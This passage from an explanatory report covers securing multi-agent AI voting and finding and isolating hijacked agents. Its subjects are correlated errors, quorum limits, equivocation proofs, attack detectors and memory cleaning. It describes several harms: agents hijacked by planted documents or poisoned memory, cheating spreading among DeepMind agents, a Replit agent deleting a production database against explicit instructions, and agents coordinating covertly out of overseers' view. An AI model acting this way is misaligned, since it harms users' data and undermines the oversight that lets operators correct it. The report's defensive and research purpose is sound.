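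Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. After allowing for accuracy and other traits, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were more likely to be shared, even when the models' makers and designs differed.

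Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models give that answer to the same question. The correction helps identify which models resemble each other, but two agents that choose the same wrong answer add two votes for it, whatever the cause.

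In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Ron and colleagues found that voting helped, but they compared it with the average program rather than the best one. Voting can help an operator who doesn't know which agent is best, but an operator who does know may get better results from that agent alone.

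Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other questions, so the comparison is rough.

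A standard formula turns such a correlation into an effective number of agents. If *n* equally accurate agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.77, three agents are worth 1.2 independent ones and seven are worth about 1.25. At 0.2, seven agents are worth 3.2. The formula applies to averages of numbers rather than to yes-or-no votes, but it shows how little a group gains from adding agents that err alike.

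Shared errors also weaken the evaluators that some groups use to score answers. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Two more numbers beside *f*

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu use two numbers alongside *f*, which counts only Byzantine agents. The first, *e*, is the largest number of compliant agents that the designer expects to approve the same bad action. The second, *u*, is the largest number of compliant votes that may be unusable when the action is good, because an agent wrongly rejects it, abstains, times out or replies in a form the program can't count. Each number has a small probability of being exceeded, δ for *e* and ε for *u*.

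With *q* as the quorum, a group has to meet three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that no bad action can pass. Such an action gets at most *f* votes from Byzantine agents and *e* from mistaken ones.
- 2*q* − *n* > *f*, so that the group can't make two contradictory decisions. This is the usual overlap rule. It doesn't include *e*, because a mistaken agent still votes only once.
- *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*, so that a good action can still pass when the Byzantine agents stay silent and *u* of the other votes are unusable.

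The second condition gives a firm guarantee. The first and third both hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ − ε.

For the database vote, *n* is 7, *f* is 2 and *q* is 5. The first condition limits *e* to 2, so the group can tolerate two company agents making the same mistake, but not three. The third condition requires *u* to be 0, so one slow company agent can stall a good decision if agents 6 and 7 refuse to vote. A quorum of six would protect against three company agents making the same mistake, but the two malicious agents could then block every deletion.

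The company therefore needs a larger group to do better on both counts. The table applies the three conditions with *f* = 2.

| Shared false approvals (*e*) | Unusable votes (*u*) | Smallest group (*n*) | Quorum (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 8 |

The company needs far fewer agents if it keeps *e* separate from *f*. If it treated three mistaken agents as fully Byzantine, it would need 3 × (2 + 3) + 1 = 16 agents.

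These sizes are enough only if *e* stays the same as the group grows. If the new agents read the same broken log, *e* grows with them. When one fault can mislead every compliant agent, *e* equals *n* − *f*, and the first condition requires a quorum larger than the whole group. He and Yu prove a similar limit for copies of one model. If some flaw makes enough copies approve a bad action, the risk of a bad approval is at least the probability of that flaw, however many copies the operator adds.

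They also prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee a correct decision. The same signed approvals could arrive whether or not the database is in use, and a program that sees only the approvals must treat both cases alike. To guarantee a correct decision, the program needs something else, such as a reliable check of the facts or a justified limit on *e*.

To estimate *e*, an operator runs the whole group on cases with known answers and records how many agents approve each bad action together. Measuring agents two at a time isn't enough. For example, three agents may each err in half of all cases, with no correlation between any two of them. All three err together in a quarter of cases if the number of agents in error is always odd, with every such combination equally likely, but they never all err together if that number is always even.

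He and Yu warn that a few hundred cases can't support a claim of one bad approval in a million. They suggest repeating the measurement every 30 days and whenever a model, tool or data source changes. The paper works through a calculation for seven agents using invented figures. The company can't make this measurement for its own question because it has no collection of labelled deletions.

### Counting causes instead of agents

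*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no such collection. The designer lists the faults that could mislead the reviewers, such as a stale log, a corrupted document or a broken tool, and traces which reviewers each fault can reach. The measure, called the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of listed faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. The list also includes a private error for each reviewer, so the cut can't be larger than the quorum.

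Suppose agents 1 to 3 read the usage log, agents 4 and 5 read records of network traffic, and the outside company controls agents 6 and 7. No single fault affects five agents, but a broken log and a dishonest outside company together do, so the cut is two. If agents 1 to 5 all read the same log, the cut is one.

Adding agents can't raise the cut while the quorum stays at five. If a set of faults reaches five of the seven agents, it still reaches those five after an eighth joins, and five approvals are still enough. The cut is the size of the smallest such set, so it can't grow, and it may shrink if the new agent shares a source with others. This proof assumes only that the new agent doesn't change what the existing agents rely on.

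The company has to separate its sources or raise the quorum. If it adds two agents with their own sources and requires six approvals, the broken log and the dishonest company together affect only five agents, and the cut rises to three.

One of He and Yu's examples closely resembles the company's deletion. An agent proposes to delete a copy of an orders database, which is safe only if no queries are running on it and it is less than five seconds behind the original. Three queries are running, but the cloud provider's monitoring service reports none. The network records and the database's own status page show the activity. Three reviewers that all read the monitoring service may all approve the deletion. If each relies on a different one of these three sources, two of them reject it.

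The example is one of 120 tasks that He and Yu wrote for testing language models, but they did not run the tasks on any model. Their results come from a simulation in which a fault corrupts one source and three reviewers vote on an unsafe action. The table shows how often the simulated group approved it.

| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
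| Three models, one source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, three sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The reviewers in this simulation were simple programs, not language models, and each failed with a preset probability when the fault reached it. The results therefore confirm that the arithmetic works, but they are not evidence of how real agents behave. They also don't show that using several models is pointless, because the comparison left out flaws shared by every copy of a model. Such a flaw would reach all three reviewers in the third row, even though their sources are separate.

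In the simulation, larger groups did slightly worse when they shared a source. A single reviewer approved 96.2% of the unsafe actions, three approved 99.6%, and groups of five and seven approved them all. A single reviewer occasionally resisted the bad data, but in a larger group the majority outvoted any reviewer that did. Separate sources also helped because reviewers then disagreed in about 91% of cases instead of 26%, and an operator can treat disagreement as a warning.

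The cut counts only listed causes. Two reviewers that use different monitoring services may appear independent, giving a cut of two if both must approve. If both services draw on one database, the true cut is one. Finding such a hidden link can lower the cut but never raise it. The cut is a true minimum only if every wrong approval traces back to a listed cause and the map includes every agent that each cause can reach.

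The cut also isn't a probability. Three unreliable sources give a higher cut than one excellent source, but they aren't necessarily safer.

### Requiring separate evidence

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes another approach, in which language models may propose an action and the reasoning behind it, but ordinary code decides whether to allow it. The code checks each step of the reasoning against written rules and traces it back to signed measurements. It then looks for the largest set of complete arguments that have no source in common, rather than counting agents.

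To tolerate *f* faulty sources, an action needs *f* + 1 arguments, no two of which share a source. The faulty sources can then spoil at most *f* of the arguments, which leaves at least one intact. Three arguments that rest on sources 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 count as only one, because any two of them share a source. Five agents that all cite the same measurement also provide only one argument, but a single agent can provide three if it cites three separate sources.

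A second check handles evidence that fits more than one explanation. If a database stops answering, it may have crashed, or a network fault may have cut it off while it is still running. Replacing it with a backup is right in the first case, but in the second it would leave two databases accepting changes. The code rules out an explanation only when at least *f* + 1 separate sources contradict it, and allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining explanations. If there is no such action, it runs a read-only test to gather more evidence or hands the case to a person.

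He and Yu tested this on 36 cases, 31 of which satisfied the system's assumptions. One agent with access to all the measurements did as well as five. In both setups the system carried out all nine useful actions and none that broke a safety rule, but the single agent took 36 calls and the five agents took 216. A majority vote among five agents after a debate let through six unsafe actions. The agents were fixed programs, so the comparison tests the checking code, not how well language models reason.

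In an earlier pilot with five real language models, the system approved no unsafe actions in 40 cases, compared with three under debate, but it also blocked action in all 19 incidents that had a safe remedy. He and Yu found that the code had thrown out many valid arguments because the agents that made them had voted for caution, and they corrected the error.

An early version also let through one unsafe action in the 36 cases because it combined measurements from before and after a change. He and Yu fixed the fault and then wrote 12 new cases, in which the fixed version let through no unsafe actions.

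The protection depends on the assumptions. He and Yu deliberately broke them in five further cases, for example with a faulty rule or with more faulty sources than the system could tolerate, and the system allowed the unsafe action every time. Somebody also has to write the rules and correctly record which sources are separate. He and Yu acknowledge that an ordinary program is faster and more reliable than a language model for small, well-structured tasks. The company's question about recent queries is such a task.

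### What others have tested

He and Yu wrote all three papers, designed the simulation, wrote the test cases and decided the right answers. The proofs don't depend on any of this, and readers can check them. Other researchers have confirmed the premise that agents share errors. Besides the studies of models and programs above, He and Yu cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that polling models can amplify a shared misconception, and Turkmen and colleagues, who found that the gains from voting level off as a group grows. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a way to test independence across twelve models and five programming languages.

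The proposed remedy has much less independent support. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same questions, and Ron and colleagues gave every agent the same specification. Because neither experiment varied the evidence, they can't show how much separate sources reduce bad approvals. An outside team could find out by running the 120 tasks on current models. Until then, separating sources is a sensible precaution, but the simulation alone is not a reason to expect a drop from 97% to 7% in practice.

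### Separating the company's sources

The company can apply the idea to its own vote in four steps.

1. **List the causes.** The company's list includes the usage-log collector, the backup catalogue, the retention policy, the language model behind its agents, and the outside company.
2. **Trace who depends on each.** At first the log, the catalogue and the policy reach all seven agents, and the company's model reaches agents 1 to 5. Each of these causes reaches a quorum by itself, so the cut is one. The company should follow every source back to its origin and treat an unknown link as a shared one.
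3. **Replace the shared sources.** Each agent still checks every fact, but through a different source.
4. **Recompute the cut and vote again.** The old votes rest on the old sources, so the company should discard them.

The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Agent | Evidence that nobody uses the database | Evidence of a working backup | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usage log | Backup catalogue | A |
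| 2 | Usage log | Test restore | B |
| 3 | Network traffic | Backup catalogue | B |
| 4 | Network traffic | Test restore | A |
| 5 | Database's list of open connections | Second restore on another machine | C |
| 6 and 7 | Outside company's monitoring | Outside company's records | D |

No more than two agents share any source or model in the table. A bad approval needs five votes, so it takes at least three separate faults. This assumes that the outside company uses a different model. If the outside company won't disclose its model, the company has to assume the worst, for instance that agents 6 and 7 also run on model A. A flaw in that model would then affect four agents, and one more fault would be enough for a bad approval.

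If agents 6 and 7 make a false report about the backup, the company's five agents can also contradict it. They couldn't do so if the company divided the facts, rather than the sources, among the agents.

The retention policy remains a problem because all seven agents read the same one, and an error in it could mislead them all. With the policy on the list, the cut is still one, however the agents are arranged. A person who knows why the company keeps the records should review the policy. Even then, the company should block access to the records and keep an archived copy before it deletes anything.

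Separate sources will also make the agents disagree more often, and a quorum of five out of seven allows only two to dissent. For this deletion, the company can accept a stalled vote while an employee finds out which source is wrong. The company should repeat the calculation whenever a source or a model changes, since a switch to a new monitoring provider could put all five of its agents back on one collector even if the agents stay the same.

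## Finding the faulty or hijacked agent

Suppose the company deletes the database after agents 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 approve, and an hour later customers' orders start to fail. The company has to find out which agent caused the failure, and then whether that agent was mistaken, hijacked or malicious, because the remedies differ. A mistaken agent needs better data or instructions, a hijacked one needs the planted text removed, and a malicious one should be excluded from the group.

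It can take a long time even to notice that something is wrong. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a language-model agent, however, can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

### Two signatures that convict

The strongest evidence against an agent is a pair of contradictory messages that carry its signature, such as agent 7's approval and rejection of the same request. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, describes how a group can expel an equivocator on this evidence without taking a vote:

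1. Each member signs its contribution together with the number of the round. The members pass on everything they receive.
2. A member that receives two different contributions signed with the same key for the same round ignores both. It builds a proof from the round number, the sender's name, and the fingerprints and signatures of the two contributions.
3. It sends the proof to the others, and each of them checks the two signatures for itself.
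4. Every member that holds a valid proof ignores the convicted member from then on, and recalculates any result that included it.

The proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so one compliant member that has seen both messages can convict the sender without a quorum, however many other members are malicious. In the earlier vote, agents 1, 2, 3 and 6 approved the deletion and agent 7 sent both answers. Convicting agent 7 leaves four approvals, which is too few for the deletion to pass.

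Gillespie's prototype had ten members, three of them Byzantine, and passed all 16 checks. In one check, three disconnected groups reached three different results, and all ten members agreed again once the connections returned. In another, a proof arrived after some members had already calculated a result, and all members still reached the same corrected result. The system combines numerical updates to a model, where a late correction may do little harm. When agents can do something a late correction can't undo, such as deleting a database, they need to compare their signed votes before any of them acts.

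Gillespie builds on earlier research into accountability. PeerReview, which Haeberlen, Kuznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, replays a machine's recorded messages to check whether it followed its program. Polygraph, published in 2021, is an agreement protocol that can prove which members broke its rules. The blocklace, from 2024, already expelled equivocators without a vote. Gillespie's contribution is to combine such expulsion with an averaging method that limits the effect of extreme values.

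All this evidence depends on a contradiction. If agent 6 tells everyone the same lie about the backup, it has signed only one statement, and there is no other signed statement to contradict it. Gillespie acknowledges that a member who submits plausible but false values within the rules leaves no proof. Silence isn't proof either, because a slow network can look just like an agent that refuses to answer.

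The proof also can't show who used the key. If a thief steals agent 4's key and signs two conflicting votes, agent 4 is expelled. Gillespie's design expels that identity permanently and leaves readmission under a new key to whoever manages the keys.

A language-model agent can also sign contradictory votes innocently. Suppose agent 3 signs an approval of a deletion, crashes before saving the vote, restarts, and runs its model again. This time the model rejects the deletion, and agent 3 signs a contradictory vote. To prevent this, the signing program should save each vote before sending it and refuse to sign another for the same request. If the program also runs where the model can't access it, two conflicting signatures point to a stolen key, a software fault or the operator.

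### Known answers and repeated runs

When an agent's messages don't contradict each other, the company can compare them with the facts. Agent 6 signed "backup verified", and the storage system's access log shows whether agent 6 ever opened the backup. If the log has no record of this, the claim is false, provided the log is complete and agent 6 couldn't change it.

The company can also give its agents test requests with known answers, for example to delete a test database that a program is still querying. If an agent gets a share *p* of such requests wrong, the chance that *k* tests reveal at least one error is

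1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If an agent errs in one case in ten, 22 tests give a 90% chance of catching at least one error. If it errs in one case in a hundred, a 90% chance requires 230 tests. These figures assume that the agent treats tests like real requests. A hijacked agent could pass every test if its instructions concern only one particular database. Test cases also tend to be easy. They can show that an agent overlooks live queries, but not how well it judges whether somebody might need the records for an audit.

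Another check is to rerun the agent's work. If ordinary code did the work and the calculation is exactly repeatable, a different result proves a fault. Rounding can make a calculation unrepeatable. When Gillespie's program added the same numbers in a different order, 39 of 45 distance calculations gave different results, so Gillespie uses whole-number arithmetic. Counting votes needs only whole numbers, so the company can replay the count and treat any mismatch as proof of a fault.

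A language model can give different answers to the same text even when nothing is wrong, so the company has to repeat the run several times and compare how often each answer comes up. Suppose the company has saved the exact text that agent 2's model received before the agent voted. It runs the model on that text 20 times and gets 19 approvals, so the vote was a normal response to that input. It then removes one web page from the text and gets 2 approvals in 20 runs. The page evidently caused the vote, so somebody should read it to find out whether the agent was hijacked by an instruction to approve deletions or misled by an honest but outdated statement about the database.

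*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions several research systems that use extra runs in this way. FAMAS repeats a task and looks for actions whose presence varies with whether the run succeeds or fails, while REFLECT and CausalFlow change a step and examine what happens next. These tests need saved inputs and simulated copies of the tools, so that the extra runs have no real effects.

A jury of language models is a much weaker check than a replay, even when its members agree. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation system that separates checks by code from a jury's judgements. In three example evaluations, the jury produced 47 findings, and the system counted none of them as proven. It also marked 77 jury decisions as having invalid evidence, 70 of them because their only support was a quotation that didn't appear in any source. The company can use a jury to decide what to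 investigate, but it shouldn't expel an agent based only on a jury's judgement.

### Detectors that read the message graph

Often the company has only the agents' messages to go on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, train a detector to recognise attacked agents from what they write and whom they write to. It runs after every round of discussion:

1. It draws a graph in which each agent is a point and each line shows that one agent sends messages to another.
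2. A small language model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each line in the graph gets a list too, based on the messages that travelled along it.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's list using the lists of the agents that write to it. After two updates, the list also reflects agents two links away. The detector can therefore judge a message in the context of what others said.
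4. A final formula turns the list into a score *s* and the score into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), that the agent is under attack. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.
5. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it considers risky, so the others no longer receive their messages.

The network learns from discussions in which each agent is labeled as attacked or not. Wang and colleagues produced these discussions by assigning some agents in each group to spread false information, or by corrupting those agents' tools or memory. The training groups ran on GPT-4o mini, and the tests also used other models.

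The main measure was the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds of discussion. In one test, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions in a star-shaped network. Over the three rounds, this share rose from 25% to 74% without the detector, but only to 29% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight also worked in larger groups, lowering the share from 51% to 12% among 65 agents.

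The detector did not always help. When the attack came through tools, groups running on Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the detector in all four network layouts. In the chain layout, the share of misbehaving agents rose from 21% to 29%. On school mathematics problems, the attacks did little damage even without the detector, so it had little to prevent.

Wang and colleagues also report that the detector identified attackers with an accuracy above 80% in groups of agents with different roles. This figure is hard to interpret because their main results don't separate missed attackers from false alarms. If accuracy counts all agents, a detector that never flags an agent would be 87.5% accurate in a group of eight with one attacker.

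A detector trained on labelled attacks may also miss new kinds of attack. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes a successor, BlindGuard, that avoids this by learning only from normal behaviour. The paper also compares SAIGuard with an older method that looks for agents whose messages fit poorly with their neighbours'. In a vote, both methods may flag a lone dissenter that is right, such as agent 4 when it alone mentions the annual audit.

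### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

Hijacked agents are probably rare, so even a good detector will often be wrong when it flags an agent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, of which 10 are hijacked, and its detector catches 90% of the hijacked agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 hijacked agents and about 50 that are not hijacked.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
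|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not hijacked | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The chance that a flagged agent is really hijacked is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

Only about 15% of the flagged agents are hijacked. If the company automatically expelled every flagged agent, it would remove nine hijacked agents and about 50 that were not hijacked, and it would miss the tenth hijacked agent.

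Repeated checks make it more likely that an innocent agent is flagged. If each check has an independent 5% chance of flagging it, the chance of at least one flag in 20 checks is 64%. A detector that runs after every round soon reaches 20 checks.

Wrongly expelling an agent from a small voting group also makes the group less able to tolerate the malicious agents that remain. Seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine members, but six can tolerate only one. If the company expels compliant agent 4 while agents 6 and 7 are malicious, the group becomes too small to tolerate both. If expulsion is automatic, anyone who can trigger false alarms could get compliant agents expelled.

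A flagged agent is much more likely to be hijacked when the company has other reasons to expect an attack. Suppose the company discovers that a planted document has reached its agents and estimates that 300 of the 1,000 are hijacked. The detector then raises 270 true alarms and 35 false ones, so 89% of the flagged agents are hijacked.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the original example, a second test with the same error rates, run on the 59 flagged agents, would flag about eight hijacked agents and two or three innocent ones. About 77% of the agents flagged by both tests would be hijacked, but the two tests together would miss nearly two of the ten hijacked agents. Two detectors that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as an access log or a repeated run.

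Published scores can hide the problem because they depend on the share of attackers in the test set. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) detect malicious behaviour from a model's internal calculations. They report an F1 score of 0.94 when agents act in step, 0.22 higher than graph-based detectors achieved against stealthy attacks. The F1 score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged agents that are attackers, and 1 is perfect. With the same error rates, the assumed detector above would score 0.92 on a test set in which half the agents are hijacked, but only 0.26 among the 1,000 agents.

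A flag from a detector should therefore start an investigation. In the database vote, the company can set a flagged agent's vote aside while somebody checks its evidence, and the other six can still reach five approvals. Automatic exclusion is easier to justify when an agent's key has signed two contradictory messages, but the company should still find out who used the key.

### Tracing a failed task to one step

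When a team of agents divides up a task and fails, an investigator can work backwards through the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this failure attribution and define its target precisely. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. In symbols, the agent *i* and step *t* to blame are

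(*i*\*, *t*\*) = arg min over (*i*, *t*) in *C* of *t*,

where *C* is the set of decisive mistakes.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They used the logs to judge which mistakes were decisive, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened without those mistakes.

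Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. On logs longer than about 90 steps, it almost never found the right step. The combined results were more useful. For one system with many recorded failures, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which would tell a developer where to start.

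Accuracy has improved a lot since then, mainly because newer methods trace information from step to step. Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces each error's origin and spread, and checks whether a correct action at that point would have made the task succeed. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA identified the comparison as the faulty step because the table was correct and the last step only repeated the wrong count.

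On Who&When, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. The same model, given each whole log at once, scored 62.5% and 17.9%. Logs can be long, so the amount of text a method has to process also matters. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) used 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. Their method selects the steps that led to the final result. It beat the most accurate rival method by two to three percentage points while processing at least 66% less text.

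Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 originally successful runs that failed after one error was inserted into each. Because the error's location is known, the labels are much more certain than those based on expert opinion. DeFA found the step with the error in 80.3% of a sample of these runs.

Errors that researchers insert seem easier to find than natural ones. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tested a method that checks whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error at each handover of information. For one agent system, Magentic-One, the method found the right step in 80.9% of runs with inserted errors but only 31.0% of natural failures. The tasks also differed, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

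Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one reason for such gaps. In one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stops right after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 reading the log. Models trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Guo and colleagues found another clue, a record that revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and removed it before their tests.

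Partial-credit scoring can also mislead. On a benchmark where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule scored 49.2%, but GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

Failure attribution works best when agents depend on one another's output and the log is accurate. In the database vote, five agents separately approved the deletion, which needed five approvals, so changing any one vote would have prevented it. All five wrong approvals are therefore decisive, and the rule assigns blame to whichever agent voted first. With six wrong approvals, no single vote would be decisive, and the rule would assign no blame for the votes. After a bad vote, the company should instead examine what each approving agent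 relied on.

### Faults that build up or spread

Some faults develop gradually rather than at a single moment. For example, an agent may store a slightly misleading note each week and rely on its notes a little more each time. Chu sorted 116 papers by how quickly the attacks they study take effect, and found that no benchmark in the survey tested attacks that accumulate over several sessions. Published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch slow faults.

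Comparing an agent with its own recent behaviour is a poor way to catch faults that worsen gradually. Suppose an agent approves 2% of bad deletions, and the figure rises by one percentage point a week. No week looks much worse than the one before, but after 20 weeks the agent approves 22%. The company should keep a fixed set of test cases and compare each month's results with those from the day the agent started work. It should also keep dated copies of the agent's memory to find out when a bad note first appeared.

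When faults spread, the agents that misbehave may not be the ones where the trouble began. In Wang and colleagues' undefended group of 65, the share of misbehaving agents rose from 10% to 33% after one round and 51% after three. Many of these agents had simply believed what they read. *INFA-Guard* (2026) therefore sorts agents into attackers, infected agents and unaffected ones, and aims to restore the infected agents. *PropGuard* (2026) keeps a fuller record of each round to trace how a harmful message travelled, since a single summary of an agent's messages can lose this history.

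If agent 3 votes to approve because it read agent 6's false report, expelling agent 3 leaves the cause in place. The investigator needs to know what agent 3 read before it voted, which requires a log with the time and origin of every message. The source of the error may also be outside the group. If the false report came from a note in shared memory, replacing both agents won't help, because their replacements will read the same note.

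Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that harmful coordination between agents can be indistinguishable from normal conversation, even to an observer who sees every message. Because a complete log may not reveal this coordination, the company should also check what the agents do and whether independent evidence supports their actions.

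### Mistaken, hijacked or malicious

After the failed deletion, the company can investigate the three of its own agents that approved it by changing one thing at a time. It gives them the same request with a working usage log, then with an empty memory, then with a fresh copy of their standing instructions. The change that corrects the vote suggests the cause.

| What corrects the vote | Likely explanation | What to check next |
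|---|---|---|
| A working usage log | The agent was mistaken because its data was wrong | Whether the log broke by accident or somebody altered it |
| An empty memory, or removing one document | The agent was hijacked, or it relied on an honest error | Whether the text contains instructions, and who wrote it |
| Fresh standing instructions | Somebody instructed the agent to approve, or wrote the instructions badly | Who changed them, and when |
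| None of these | The model judges such cases badly, or somebody altered the model | Whether an unmodified copy or a different model votes the same way |

If agents 1, 2 and 3 reject the deletion when they read a working log, they were compliant but had relied on the same false log, and the company should repair that log instead of expelling them.

The company can't run these tests on agents 6 and 7, and their messages alone won't reveal the cause. Only the outside company can supply the saved inputs, memory and instructions, and it has an interest in the result. The two companies should agree before the vote that each will keep these records and give the other a fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the records, but it can't prove that they were complete or true to begin with. The agents' motives may not settle which company is legally responsible for the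 loss.

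## Cutting off an agent, and guarding the authority that does it

An investigation can take days, and a hijacked agent can do more harm in the meantime, so the company often has to restrict an agent before knowing what went wrong. The company can't leave this to the other agents. The newsletter Import AI (2026) notes that when cheating spread among Google DeepMind's 100 agents, some agents tried to counter the cheaters but had no tools to stop them. A person or a program needs the authority to cut an agent off. An attacker who takes over that authority can expel good agents and keep bad ones in the group.

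### Seven steps and what they cost if the suspicion is false

Suppose a detector flags agent 3, one of the company's own, just after the agent approves the deletion. Most flags may be false alarms, so the company should begin with steps it can reverse in seconds.

1. **Stop new actions.** The program that runs agent 3's tool calls refuses new ones, and the coordinator sets its vote aside. An action already under way should finish or roll back, because stopping halfway through a data transfer can do damage of its own. If the suspicion is false, agent 3's work is late.
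2. **Cut messages.** The platform stops delivering messages to and from agent 3 and blocks its access to shared memory. If the suspicion is false, the others lose what agent 3 knows, and a vote is more likely to stall because five of the remaining six agents must agree.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Revocation means withdrawing the credentials an agent needs to act or to communicate, such as passwords, access tokens and its signing key. If the suspicion is false, the company has to issue new ones. Any other program that shared a password with agent 3 also stops working, so every agent should have its own.
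4. **Undo what can be undone.** An employee goes through the log and reverses what agent 3 has done since the first sign of trouble. If the suspicion is false, the company throws away good work, and other agents may already have built on it.
5. **Inspect memory.** The company copies agent 3's memory before anyone restarts or edits the agent, and then searches the copy for planted text. If the suspicion is false, this costs only staff time.
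6. **Replace the agent.** A new agent, built from a trusted copy of the program and instructions, takes over the work. If the suspicion is false, the company has lost whatever the old agent had learned.
7. **Readmit the agent.** Once the company has found and removed the cause, agent 3 returns. If the suspicion was false, an early return limits the cost of the mistake, but if it was right, an early return lets the attack resume.

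An agent with dangerous credentials is an exception to this order, because it can pass them to an accomplice in a single message. The company should revoke those credentials at once, even on weak evidence.

Undoing an agent's action depends on preparations made before the fault. In July 2025 an agent run by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's entire production database against explicit instructions (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*). Revoking an agent's credentials after such a deletion does not bring the data back, but an operator can restore it from a separate copy that the agent can't reach.

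### Cleaning an agent's memory

A restart does not clean a hijacked agent that keeps its memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested agents that read other people's posts while running in the background. When the agents saved their notes, false content from the posts could enter long-term memory and affect a fresh session. With one of the prompts for saving notes, this happened in 60.0% of tests about software and 46.7% of tests about reference material, even though the agents could search for the correct information.

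The effect can also take time to appear. In simulations run by the company Emergence AI, for example, the planted web address was revisited about 46 hours later. Some agents in those simulations had saved malicious content as useful technical information, according to Inc. Russia.

Deleting the planted entry may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or a learned procedure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites one study in which later memory updates renewed a planted instruction, and another in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit request and determined which tools the agent used. It is safer to restore a copy of the memory from before the first bad entry, then add back later entries, checking each one first.

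Many agents keep their memories in a vector database, which finds entries by similarity of meaning. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), these databases only mark an entry as deleted, and the data remains until a resource-intensive reorganisation removes it. Before readmitting agent 3, the company should therefore build the agent's memory in a new database instead of cleaning the old one.

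The company should then give agent 3 new keys and run it repeatedly on the saved input that led to the bad vote. If it passes, it can rejoin on trial, casting votes that the coordinator records but does not count. The trial should last weeks and include requests similar to the one that triggered the fault, since a planted memory may have no effect until the agent retrieves it.

### How SAGA connects agents and cuts them off

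Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system that decides which agents may contact one another. Its central registry, called the Provider, works as follows:

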